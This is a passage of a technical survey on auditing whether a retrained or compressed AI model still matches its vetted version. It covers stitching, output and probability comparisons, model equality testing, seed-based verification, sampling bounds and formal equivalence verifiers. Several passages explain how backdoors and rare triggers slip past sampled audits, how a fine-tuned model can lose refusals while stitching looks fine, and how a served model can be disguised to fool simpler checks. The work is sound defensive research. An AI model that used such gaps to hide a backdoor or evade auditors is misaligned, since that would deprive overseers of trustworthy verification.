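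They trained a separate detector for each layer to recognise activations that differ from the layer's normal ones. In most cases the detector could separate stitched from genuine activations almost perfectly, even though the joined network was usually very accurate. A receiver can therefore give the right answers from activations that its own network would never produce, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the sender's activations resemble those of the receiver's own network.

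### Networks that use different information

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested whether stitching could at least distinguish networks that rely on different parts of the input. They used images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour, so a network could classify them by shape or by colour. The receiver was trained on digits with random backgrounds and so relied on shape. One sender was trained to classify colours while ignoring the digits, and another was trained only on plain patches of colour. Both senders worked with the receiver at every cut tested, and the joined networks were more accurate than the receiver's own network.

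Testing on images where colour and shape always indicate the same digit can't show which of the two a network uses. If every 0 in the dataset is on red, a colour-based network labels a 7 on red as 0. The receiver's original network would label it 7.

The colour classifiers might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained and tested the connecting layer on plain patches of colour, with a receiver that had learned only from grey digits. The receiver's network was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the joined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every cut.

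They then replaced the sender's activations with random clusters. For each class, they chose a random vector, added noise to make thousands of variations, and fed these to the connecting layer. This also worked with the digit receiver. With a receiver trained on ImageNet, accuracy was only 4–5% at the first two cuts, but 96.59% at the third and 100% at the remaining three. The receiver's accuracy on real photographs was 76.13%. Smith and colleagues think stitching succeeds largely because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters represent. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to blur the clusters.

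The first experiment followed the usual procedure, using one dataset that both networks could classify, and it failed to separate colour from shape. In the experiments with plain colours and random clusters, the connecting layer learns a different task from the receiver's. A defender of stitching could object that nobody would compare two models that way, but this objection does not apply to the first experiment.

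When the cut leaves only the receiver's final linear layer W, simple algebra explains why the receiver hardly matters. If the connecting layer is a matrix M and the sender's activations are f₁(x), the joined network computes WMf₁(x). As long as no row of W is a linear combination of the other rows, one can choose M to make WM any matrix of the right size. The best joined network is then the best linear classifier on the sender's activations. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) prove a version of this result for squared error in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*.

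Suppose the sender is the earlier network that returns h₁ + h₂, and it is joined to the one that returns h₁ − h₂. A connecting layer that flips the sign of h₂ makes the joined network return h₁ + h₂, so the penalty on the sender's task is zero or below. A connecting layer could undo a swap of two labels in the same way.

This explains one of the oddest results Smith and colleagues report. They joined the first part of an ImageNet classifier to the last part of a network that recognises birdsong, and trained the connecting layer to sort photographs into ten classes. When the cut was just before the final layer, the joined network scored 88.4%, compared with the birdsong network's 77.98% on its own task. At earlier cuts, it scored between 15.4% and 75.6%. The high score at the final cut shows only that the ImageNet classifier had separated its own classes, and is not evidence that the two networks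 share anything.

### Stricter tests

Direct matching removes much of the connecting layer's freedom, and it comes with a guarantee. If a change in the receiver's activations can change its output by at most κ times as much, then

‖g₂(s(f₁(x))) − g₂(g₁(x))‖ ≤ κ · ‖s(f₁(x)) − g₁(x)‖

With κ = 3 and a matching error of 0.01, the joined network's output is within 0.03 of the receiver's on that input. Insulla and colleagues use this inequality to bound the stitching penalty. They note that a low penalty doesn't require similar activations.

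Balogh and Jelasity also used Ding and colleagues' method to test whether direct matching scores tracked the accuracy of small classifiers trained on the same activations. When they scored direct matching by the joined network's accuracy, the rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.98 across three datasets and two architectures. They recommend direct matching as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing performance.

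Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, argue that direct matching can be too strict, because it penalises errors in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore. They also show that it can rate two networks as similar when they use different information. They trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images that each contained a coloured pixel that revealed the class. This sender did only slightly better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Yet at deep cuts, every standard form of stitching they tried, including direct matching, rated it as highly similar to a normal classifier.

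Their alternative looks for inputs that the sender can't tell apart:

1. Take a training image x, and start a second image x′ from random noise.
2. Adjust x′ until the sender's activations at the cut are nearly the same as for x.
3. Train the connecting layer on many such images, with the receiver's own response to x′ as the target.
4. Test the joined network on ordinary images and measure how closely its predictions agree with those of the receiver's original network.

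If the sender looks only at the coloured pixel, x′ needs only the right pixel, and the rest can remain noise. The receiver's network then responds to x′ as it would to noise, so the connecting layer learns targets that are useless for real images. In the experiments, the agreement for this sender quickly fell to chance as more of its layers replaced the receiver's, but it fell less for a sender that differed from the receiver only in its random starting weights.

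In 2023, Balogh and Jelasity found that ordinary classifiers and classifiers trained to resist adversarial images (images altered to cause mistakes) were functionally similar. Using the stricter test, Athanasiadis and colleagues found clear differences between them. They acknowledge that there is no independent standard of true similarity to check their scores against, and that they studied only image classifiers. The test may also be stricter than some auditors need, since noise-like images that no user would send can lower a score.

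Grant (2025) raises a different problem in *Model Alignment Search*. Stitching can use information that the sender contains but doesn't act on. Suppose a fine-tuned language model still represents whether a request is dangerous but no longer refuses dangerous requests. A connecting layer could pass that information to the last part of the older model, and the joined model would refuse them. The stitching result would look excellent even though the fine-tuned model had lost this behaviour.

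Grant's method rotates each network's activations to separate the information that affects its behaviour from the rest. It then transfers only that information between the networks, in both directions, and checks whether the outputs change as they should. For example, Grant trained small networks to read a series of tokens and then produce the same number of tokens. If one network has read three tokens and another five, moving the count from the second to the first should make the first produce five. Grant also compared versions of a small language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, that were fine-tuned to be toxic or non-toxic, and reports that the method can reveal the toxicity.

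### Stitching a retrained model to its earlier version

In the earlier example, the developer froze the first 20 layers of a 32-layer model and retrained the rest. If an auditor cuts both versions after layer 20, joining the old first part to the new last part gives exactly the new model, and the opposite combination gives exactly the old one. The penalty is zero or below in both directions, because the connecting layer can pass its input through unchanged. But the retraining could still have removed every refusal or added a backdoor.

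When the first part comes from the retrained model, a good result supports only the claim that, on the tested data, that model's activations still contain enough information for the task, in a form that a simple map can pass to the older layers. A team that monitors a model by reading its activations could take this as a sign that a refitted monitor may work. It isn't evidence that the old monitor works without refitting, or that the retrained model uses the information as its predecessor did.

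A bad result is hard to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity consider ordinary stitching suitable for showing that two representations are *not* functionally similar, but Smith and colleagues point out that training may have failed to find a good connecting layer, or that the sender may be weak at its own task. When they joined a network trained on ImageNet photographs with altered textures to a standard ImageNet classifier, accuracy never rose above 49.17%, compared with the classifier's own 76.13%. The sender's accuracy on its own task was only 56.18%.

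Even a perfectly trained linear connecting layer can fail between networks that compute the same function. The two networks that return x²y² are an example, since one multiplies x² and y² and the other squares xy. Stitching works when the network that squares xy is the sender, because the connecting layer can copy xy into both of the receiver's inputs, and their product is x²y². It fails in the other direction because the receiver needs xy or −xy, and no linear map can produce either from x² and y².

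An auditor can rule out some of these explanations by first trying to connect the vetted version to a copy of itself whose residual stream has been rotated. The rotation leaves the model's function unchanged, and a linear connecting layer can undo it exactly. If the training procedure can't find that layer, its failure on a retrained model is weak evidence that the two models compute different things.

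If a new model descends from the same base as the old one, an engineer may be able to join their parts directly, without a connecting layer, because fine-tuned models usually kept their parents' coordinates in Sweeney's comparisons. A good result then can't be due to the layer learning the task, or a bad one to the layer training poorly. The test can still miss a backdoor, as can any test on sampled inputs.

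## How much can be learned by comparing outputs?

Comparing outputs avoids the main difficulty with comparing weights, because parameter symmetries never change an output. It also doesn't require working out which parts of the two networks correspond. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a classifier's outputs have a fixed meaning. The third score, for example, belongs to the same class in both models. Many output comparisons need no access to the weights, so a customer can run them on a model hosted on a company's servers.

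The drawback is still that every result depends on the inputs tried.

### Disagreement and accuracy

The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, also known as churn, which is the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. Suppose each answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. If both give the same wrong answers to the same ten questions, they never disagree. If one is wrong on questions 1 to 10 and the other on questions 11 to 20, they disagree on 20 questions. That is the maximum, because at least one model must be wrong wherever they differ. In general, for error rates e₁ and e₂, the disagreement rate is at least |e₁ − e₂| and at most e₁ + e₂ (or 1, if the sum is larger).

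Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, prove that if two models both have accuracy α, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. Two models with 90% accuracy may both be right on only 80% of the questions, and two with 60% accuracy on only 20%.

A low disagreement rate can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two safety filters each flag 1% of requests, chosen independently at random. They disagree on only about 2% of requests, even though their decisions are unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance and subtracting the result from 1. These two filters get a kappa of 0, while filters that always agree get 1.

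### Flips after compression and updates

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied language models compressed by six quantization methods. They counted flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by at most 2%, but as many as 13.6% of answers flipped.

The two kinds of flip nearly cancel because wrong answers change more often than right ones. This makes up for the fact that a wrong answer to a four-option question has only one right option to move to, while a right answer has three wrong ones. Dutta and colleagues found that the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices is usually smaller when the model is wrong, so a small disturbance is more likely to change the answer. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of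 the right answers on a test of general knowledge and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and compression changes 5% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Three right answers become wrong. Eight wrong answers change, and if a third of those become right, the model gains about three. Its accuracy is almost the same, but eleven answers have changed.

A new version of a model can get many questions wrong that the old version got right, even when it is better overall. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted these losses, called negative flips, between successive versions of small open models released from December 2023 to April 2025. They used tests including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on knowledge and reasoning) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

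| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: right answers lost | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

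The losses on MMLU-Pro probably overstate the problem. The old versions got only 28–42% of those questions right, so some of the correct answers that the new versions lost were probably lucky guesses. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the Mistral result on GSM8K, because a model rarely guesses the number that solves a word problem. Version 0.3 was much more accurate there, yet it failed 132 of the 559 problems that version 0.2 had solved.

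An auditor who could predict which answers will flip could recheck only those. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, including the new model's confidence and the difference between the two models' probabilities, and none worked best across all tasks and updates. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence from the new model predicted negative flips well among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. Without that knowledge, which an auditor of live traffic usually lacks, low confidence predicted these flips only slightly better than chance.

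Some flips are not caused by the update. In Usama and Qadir's experiment, regrouping the requests to an unchanged model altered up to a fifth of its replies. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a sensible remedy from other researchers, which is to count how many decisions flip without an update when one restarts the model, regroups its requests or changes the software that runs it, and then report only the flips beyond that number.

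### Comparing probabilities

Counting changed answers discards information about how sure each model was. If the probability of the top answer falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the answer stays the same, but the model has changed considerably. A divergence measures the change in the whole distribution. For old probabilities p and new probabilities q, two common choices are

total variation = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| and KL divergence = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

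With two possible answers, a change from (0.90, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.40) has a total variation of 0.30. A change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) has a total variation of only 0.02, but it changes the top answer. KL divergence depends on which model comes first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) examined how these numbers relate to changed decisions in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Each copy predicted the next token at every position in the same text as its original, so an early difference couldn't change the text used for later predictions. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average total variation of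 0.04 therefore meant about 4% of token choices had changed.

KL divergence was a worse guide than total variation for comparing results from different models and texts. Among pairs of results whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%, KL was lower for the copy with more changes in 10.8% of cases, compared with 1.3% for total variation. This happens because KL grows with the square of a small change. Suppose one copy has a KL of 0.01 at each of ten tokens, and another has 0.1 at one token and zero at the other nine. Both average 0.01. But the size of the change at each token is roughly proportional to the square root of KL, and the square roots add up to 1 for the first copy and 0.32 for the second. The first copy should therefore change about three times as many tokens.

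Almeida Felicio observed the ratio near one in compressed models, did not test fine-tuning, and warns against assuming that the ratio carries over. The ratio also doesn't show whether the changes matter. Two compressed copies of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL and nearly the same rate of changed tokens on mathematics problems, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

### Sampled text as a two-sample problem

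Chat models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can give two different replies to the same prompt. A different reply is therefore not evidence of a different model. Comparing models by their outputs means testing whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution, which statisticians call a two-sample problem.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test for people who use a model through a company's servers. The company may have quantized or fine-tuned the model without telling them. The test has five steps:

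1. State the null hypothesis. If P is the reference model and Q is the model on the company's servers, the hypothesis is that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every reply y to every prompt x in a chosen set.
2. Collect replies from both models. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with an average of ten replies per prompt from each model.
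3. Score the similarity of every two replies to the same prompt with a string kernel, a function that compares two pieces of text. The kernel they chose counts the positions where both replies have the same token. "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" match in two positions, if each word is one token.
4. Calculate the average similarity within P's replies, plus the average within Q's, minus twice the average between the two sets. The result is near zero if the models are the same.
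5. Find out how large this number gets by chance, by drawing both sets from P many times. Reject the null hypothesis if the observed number is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

For example, suppose P answers a question "yes" 90% of the time, Q answers "yes" 60% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no". Two replies from P match with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, two replies from Q match with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and a reply from P matches one from Q with probability 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. The statistic is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

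The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference. With ten replies per prompt, the median power was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern added to the text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

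Passing the test doesn't prove that two models are the same. At 77.4% power, it misses nearly a quarter of real differences. This kernel also cannot detect some differences, however many replies one collects. If P writes AA or BB and Q writes AB or BA, each with equal probability, then each letter appears half the time in each position for both models. The statistic is therefore zero on average, although the two models never write the same string.

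Gao and colleagues applied the test in summer 2024 to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which customers send requests. Nine companies used these endpoints to serve four Llama models. To allow for ordinary differences in precision, the test flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights. It flagged 11 of the 31. The replies from one Llama 3 8B endpoint differed from those of Meta's version about as much as the replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

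A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse or less safe, because the test flags any change in the distribution of replies that its kernel can detect. The test is therefore less useful after deliberate fine-tuning, when everyone already knows that the distribution has changed. The size of the statistic is more informative then, because it estimates how far the replies have moved on the chosen prompts. To measure that, an auditor needs the vetted version or enough saved replies from it.

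### Checking outputs with a shared random seed

An auditor who can reproduce the random choices can run a stricter check. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. Even with the same seed, rounding errors can change a close decision between two tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows for these errors.

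Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each token's logit and taking the largest total. If ℓᵢ is the logit of token i, gᵢ is its random number and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, the total is

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and reply together, recreates the random numbers from the seed, and finds the token with the largest total at each position. The score for each position is that largest total minus the total for the token the server sent. The score is zero when the two tokens match, and a cap keeps rare extreme values from dominating the average.

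Suppose the trusted copy gives "big" a total of 2.10 and "large" a total of 2.08. If the server sent "large", the score is 0.02, which a small rounding error could explain. If "large" had a total of −1 instead, the score would be 3.10, which rounding would be unlikely to explain. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with scores from runs known to be correct, including runs on other hardware.

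In these tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the server ran the right model. Karvonen and colleagues could separate a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly with 300 tokens of output. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory in 8-bit numbers, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. In one model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to detect when the correct runs came from different kinds of hardware.

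The shared seed also makes cheating harder. Karvonen and colleagues tested a simpler check that used only the average probability the trusted model gave to the server's tokens. When they adjusted a quantized model's temperature to bring that average back to its expected value, the simpler check did little better than guessing. DiFR still detected the quantized model, because matching an average doesn't reproduce the individual random choices.

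DiFR needs the model's weights, the seed and the exact sampling procedure, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so no seed is needed, but a dishonest company could run the right model only for those requests. DiFR can give good evidence that a server still runs the vetted version, but an auditor of a retrained model needs to know whether the new version is equally safe, which DiFR can't show.

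### What can a test with no disagreements rule out?

Suppose an auditor draws n requests independently from some source, runs the old and new models on each, and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

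Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate of disagreement were above 3/n, a test on n inputs would include at least one disagreement more than 95% of the time.

With n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0003, or 0.03%. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, that allows up to 300,000 disagreements a day. To bring the bound down to one a day, the auditor would need about three billion tests without a single disagreement. If one of the n tests shows a disagreement, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

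When replies are random or the update is meant to change some answers, the auditor can count a more specific event, such as the old model refusing a request and the new one complying. The same formula then bounds the rate of that event, as long as the auditor can recognise it reliably.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions give much less information than 10,000 separate questions, because a model that handles one wording well will probably handle the others well too.

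The bound also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 test requests were in Welsh. For Welsh alone, n is 100 and the bound is 3%. If the service becomes popular in Wales and half of its requests are in Welsh, the overall disagreement rate could be about 1.5%, which is 50 times the original bound. If the test had no Welsh requests, it would give no bound for them.

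This kind of sampling almost never catches a rare trigger. If an attacker sends a trigger once in a billion requests, a random sample of 10,000 requests has about one chance in 100,000 of containing it. A test run before the attacker first uses the trigger can catch it only if someone guesses it. More data of the same kind doesn't help much. In the house-number experiment, for example, outputs on clean images barely revealed the backdoor.

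An auditor who searches for unusual inputs may find a difference that random sampling would miss. But the rule of three doesn't apply to such a search, so finding nothing gives no bound on the disagreement rate. Theoretical work shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of querying will reveal. Ruling out every disagreement requires a proof that covers all inputs.

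## Can two networks be proved equal on every input?

A program called a verifier can prove that two small networks are equivalent at every point in a stated region of inputs. The region is usually a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each input. Sampling gives only a probable upper limit on how often the networks disagree.

The verifier usually tries to prove either ε-equivalence (the outputs always differ by less than ε) or top-1 equivalence (the highest-scoring class is always the same). A counterexample is any input in the region that breaks the condition. Tensor similarity can show algebraically whether two single bilinear layers are exactly equal, but ordinary networks need a search.

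### Why the search is hard

A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running both networks on it and comparing the outputs, but finding one is much harder. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a counterexample to ε-equivalence exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a method that solves all of them quickly. Proving ε-equivalence means showing that no counterexample exists, which is coNP-complete. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues proved that top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete too.

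The 2021 proof turns an older problem into a question about equivalence. The older problem asks whether any input to a single network N satisfies a list of linear constraints on N's input and output, and earlier researchers had shown that it is NP-complete. The conversion has four steps:

1. Write each constraint as c·v ≤ b, where v is N's input or output. The constraint fails exactly when c·v − b is positive.
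2. Calculate max(0, c·v − b + ε) for each constraint, and let d be the largest result. Then d ≤ ε exactly when every constraint holds.
3. Build another network that outputs N(x) + max(0, 2ε − d). ReLU units can do all these calculations.
4. Ask whether N and the new network are ε-equivalent. Their outputs differ by max(0, 2ε − d), which is at least ε exactly when d ≤ ε.

Suppose the only constraint is that N's output is at most 3, and ε is 1. If N outputs 2.5, then d = 0.5 and the two networks differ by 1.5, so the input is a counterexample. If N outputs 5, then d = 3 and the networks agree. Every counterexample is therefore a solution to the older problem, so a fast method for checking equivalence would also solve that problem quickly.

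This result describes the worst case. Once we fix which ReLU units are on, both networks are linear, and standard methods quickly find the largest difference between them. The problem is hard because there are so many on-off patterns. Two networks with 200 hidden units each have 2⁴⁰⁰ possible patterns between them, or about 10¹²⁰. Most of these never occur within a small region of inputs, so a verifier checking only that region can often finish with far less work.

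### Tracking the difference between two networks

A simple verifier could bound each network's output separately and then subtract. Differential verification bounds the difference itself, one layer at a time. If a and b are the two networks' activations at some layer, the next linear layer gives

W₁a − W₂b = W₁(a − b) + (W₁ − W₂)b

plus any difference in the biases. The new difference depends only on the old difference and on the change in the weights, which is small after a small update. For a single unit, ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) always lies between 0 and a − b, so ReLU never increases the difference.

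Compare these two networks for x between −1 and 1:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(1 − x)

g(x) = 2·ReLU(1.01x) + 3·ReLU(1 − x)

The sums going into the first units of f and g differ by at most 0.01, and their other units are identical. The outputs therefore differ by at most 0.02, which proves ε-equivalence for ε = 0.05. Bounding each network separately would put f between 0 and 8 and g between 0 and 8.02, which would allow a difference of up to 8.02. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a simpler example with two copies of one network, where tracking the difference yields a bound of exactly zero.

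VeryDiff, the verifier that Teuber and colleagues built in 2024, works as follows:

1. Pass the whole region through both networks, layer by layer, and keep bounds on each network's activations and on their difference. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input.
2. Compare the final bounds on the difference with ε. If they are small enough, the region is proved.
3. If not, run both networks on a specific input to look for a real counterexample.
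4. If there is none, cut the region in half along the input that seems to affect the bounds most, and repeat for each half.

For ε = 0.015, the bound of 0.02 in the example is too large to prove that the networks agree within ε. Splitting the region at x = 0 settles the left half, where the first unit is off in both networks and the difference is zero. In the right half, the input x = 1 is a counterexample because it gives a difference of 0.02.

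The bounds always contain the true difference, so a proof is valid in exact arithmetic, but VeryDiff is not guaranteed to reach an answer. Complete verifiers will reach one given enough time, because they can split the problem by whether a chosen unit is on or off, and there are only finitely many such cases. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits on whether the difference between two paired units is positive or negative, for the closely related problem of comparing one network's outputs on two similar inputs.

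Tracking the difference also assumes that hidden units in the same position correspond. If g is a copy of f with its two hidden units swapped, the same calculation with simple intervals puts the difference between −11 and 12, although it is always zero. That range is wider than the one from bounding the two networks separately. An auditor would first have to undo the swap by weight matching.

### Networks with larger differences

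Teuber and colleagues' 2021 method can compare networks with dissimilar weights and even different architectures. It cuts the input region wherever a ReLU unit in the first network switches on or off, then passes each piece through the second network and cuts again in the same way. Both networks are linear on every final piece, so the largest difference between them is easy to find. In the example above, one cut at x = 0 is enough, and f − g is 0 on the left and −0.02x on the right.

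The number of pieces can grow exponentially, so the method uses approximate bounds wherever they are tight enough. This and other improvements cut the total time on nine test problems from 54,390 seconds to 1,553.

Four of those problems used networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions, with five inputs and ε = 0.05. Comparing the originals with retrained versions took 167 and 327 seconds, and comparing them with smaller networks trained to imitate them took 85 and 109 seconds. An older method that treats the two networks as one optimisation problem ran out of time after three hours on three of the four. ReluDiff, an earlier tool that tracks differences, was quick when the weights had only been stored at lower precision, which changed them by about 0.00009 on average. Retraining changed them by about 0.48, and ReluDiff could not prove equivalence for those networks with ε of 0.05 or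 less.

Finding counterexamples was easier than proving equivalence. With a limit of two minutes per case, the 2021 method found a counterexample in 890 of the 900 cases where the region contained at least one.

### What size of network can a verifier handle?

In 2024, Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on pruned networks, again allowing two minutes for each question (one pair of networks and one region).

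| Networks | Change | ε | Questions | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance, hidden layers of 50 units | 5–30% of units pruned | 0.05 | 306 | 150 |
| Handwritten digits, two hidden layers of 100 units | 5% of units pruned | 1.0 | 701 | 352 |
| Handwritten digits, up to three hidden layers of 1,024 units | 21% or 51% of weights pruned, then retrained | 1.0 | 3,200 | 484 |

VeryDiff found counterexamples for 153 of the collision-avoidance questions, which left only three open. On the retrained digit networks, it found counterexamples for 310 questions, which left about three quarters open. Retraining after pruning is closer to what developers do when they update a vetted model.

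The regions for the digit networks were small. In some, every pixel of an image could change by at most 3 to 6 brightness levels. A backdoor trigger patch changes its pixels far more, so a proof for such a region doesn't cover it. In other regions, 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value while the rest stayed fixed. A proof there would cover every trigger confined to those pixels in that image, but an auditor would have to choose the right pixels.

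Verifiers that check a single network have handled larger models. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) completed a proof for a large residual network that sorts small photographs into a hundred classes. They split the work between two graphics processors because memory is a major limit. For one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, the weights alone take about 4 gigabytes, and the verifier also has to store its bounds.

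Language models are much larger still. The biggest digit network in the VeryDiff tests has 3,072 hidden units, while Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward units for every token it processes, plus attention layers. According to Teuber and colleagues, none of the equivalence verifiers available in 2024 had a principled way to account for rounding errors, so their proofs apply to the mathematical functions and not strictly to the software that runs them.

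Some of the work of verifying an old model can carry over to a new one. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network when verifying a compressed version. This worked fairly well after quantization, which mostly preserved the pattern of active units, and less well after pruning. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that allows for changes in the weights. A property proved for a range of weights would still hold after any update that stays within that range.

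### Proofs for confident predictions

Bounding the difference between two networks doesn't help much with proving top-1 equivalence, because when the top scores are close, a tiny difference can change the top class. On the retrained digit networks, VeryDiff proved top-1 equivalence for 1,433 of 2,400 questions when it didn't track the difference but only 1,401 when it did, because the extra calculation used up time.

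Teuber and colleagues therefore proposed δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires the new network to choose the same class only where the old network's confidence is at least δ. If softmax gives class i a probability of at least δ, then its score z leads every other score by a known margin:

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)) for every other class j

For δ = 0.9 the margin is about 2.2. If an update changes every score by less than 1.1, the top class stays the same, so proving that bound is enough to prove that the two networks choose the same class. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses the same argument to transfer a robustness proof from a pruned network to its original. If no score differs between the two networks by more than τ anywhere in the region, a lead of more than 2τ in the pruned network guarantees the same class in the original.

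This weaker requirement made larger regions possible, but only for very small networks. The main test used networks that classify jets of particles at CERN and have two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 units. The regions extended up to three standard deviations from the average input. Given ten minutes for each of 1,600 questions, VeryDiff proved equivalence for 77 and found counterexamples for 1,427. For one network with two layers of 20 units, pruned by 10% and retrained, it proved equivalence at δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Some of the other proofs needed δ = 0.9999999, which excludes nearly every input for which the old network's output was at all uncertain.

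An auditor can use a proof of δ-top-1 equivalence to rule out a backdoor that changes the answer on a given input. This works if the region covered by the proof includes the version of the input with the trigger, and the old model is confident both with and without the trigger. The proof guarantees nothing for inputs on which the old model is unsure.

In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) relax the requirement in another way, by certifying that the outputs stay within ε on at least a share γ of the region. They consider worst-case proofs too strict for many uses because one rare input can make a compressed network fail. The certificate can be very conservative. In their example with one input, it guarantees agreement on 23.6% of inputs, although a direct calculation from the same bounds gives about 78%. Even with γ = 0.999, a trigger could lie in the uncovered thousandth of the region.

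### Proving that two implementations match

Proving equivalence is far easier when engineers move a model to different software without changing its weights. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compared models in Hugging Face's Transformers library with the same models in vLLM, a library for running them faster. Their tool, EMERGE, works on computation graphs, which list the operations that lead from the input and the weights to the output. It proceeds in five steps:

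1. Run both implementations on the same input and record every intermediate result.
2. Match the stored weights. One library may store a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, so EMERGE also tries simple rearrangements.
3. Merge operations that are the same and have matching inputs, since they must give the same result.
4. Where the operations differ but the recorded results agree, propose a general rule. For example, "linear" in one library and "addmm" in the other both multiply by a matrix and add a bias, so linear(a, cᵀ, b) = addmm(b, a, c).
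5. Check the rule, apply it wherever it fits, and continue until the two outputs match or the tool reaches its limit.

EMERGE established equivalence for models from five families, taking from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion weights. These results are not complete proofs, because a solver proved only 64 of the 86 rules EMERGE used, counting repeats across models. The other 22 involved operations whose internal steps the solver could not model, so EMERGE checked those rules on random inputs.

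The method also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new problems that developers later confirmed. In one of these, vLLM left out a step that the first Qwen model needs for long inputs, so an audit that used only short prompts would have missed the difference. EMERGE has a similar weakness. It examines only the operations that its test inputs trigger, and it missed two of the known bugs for this reason. Zhan and colleagues have not tested it on models with 200 billion weights.

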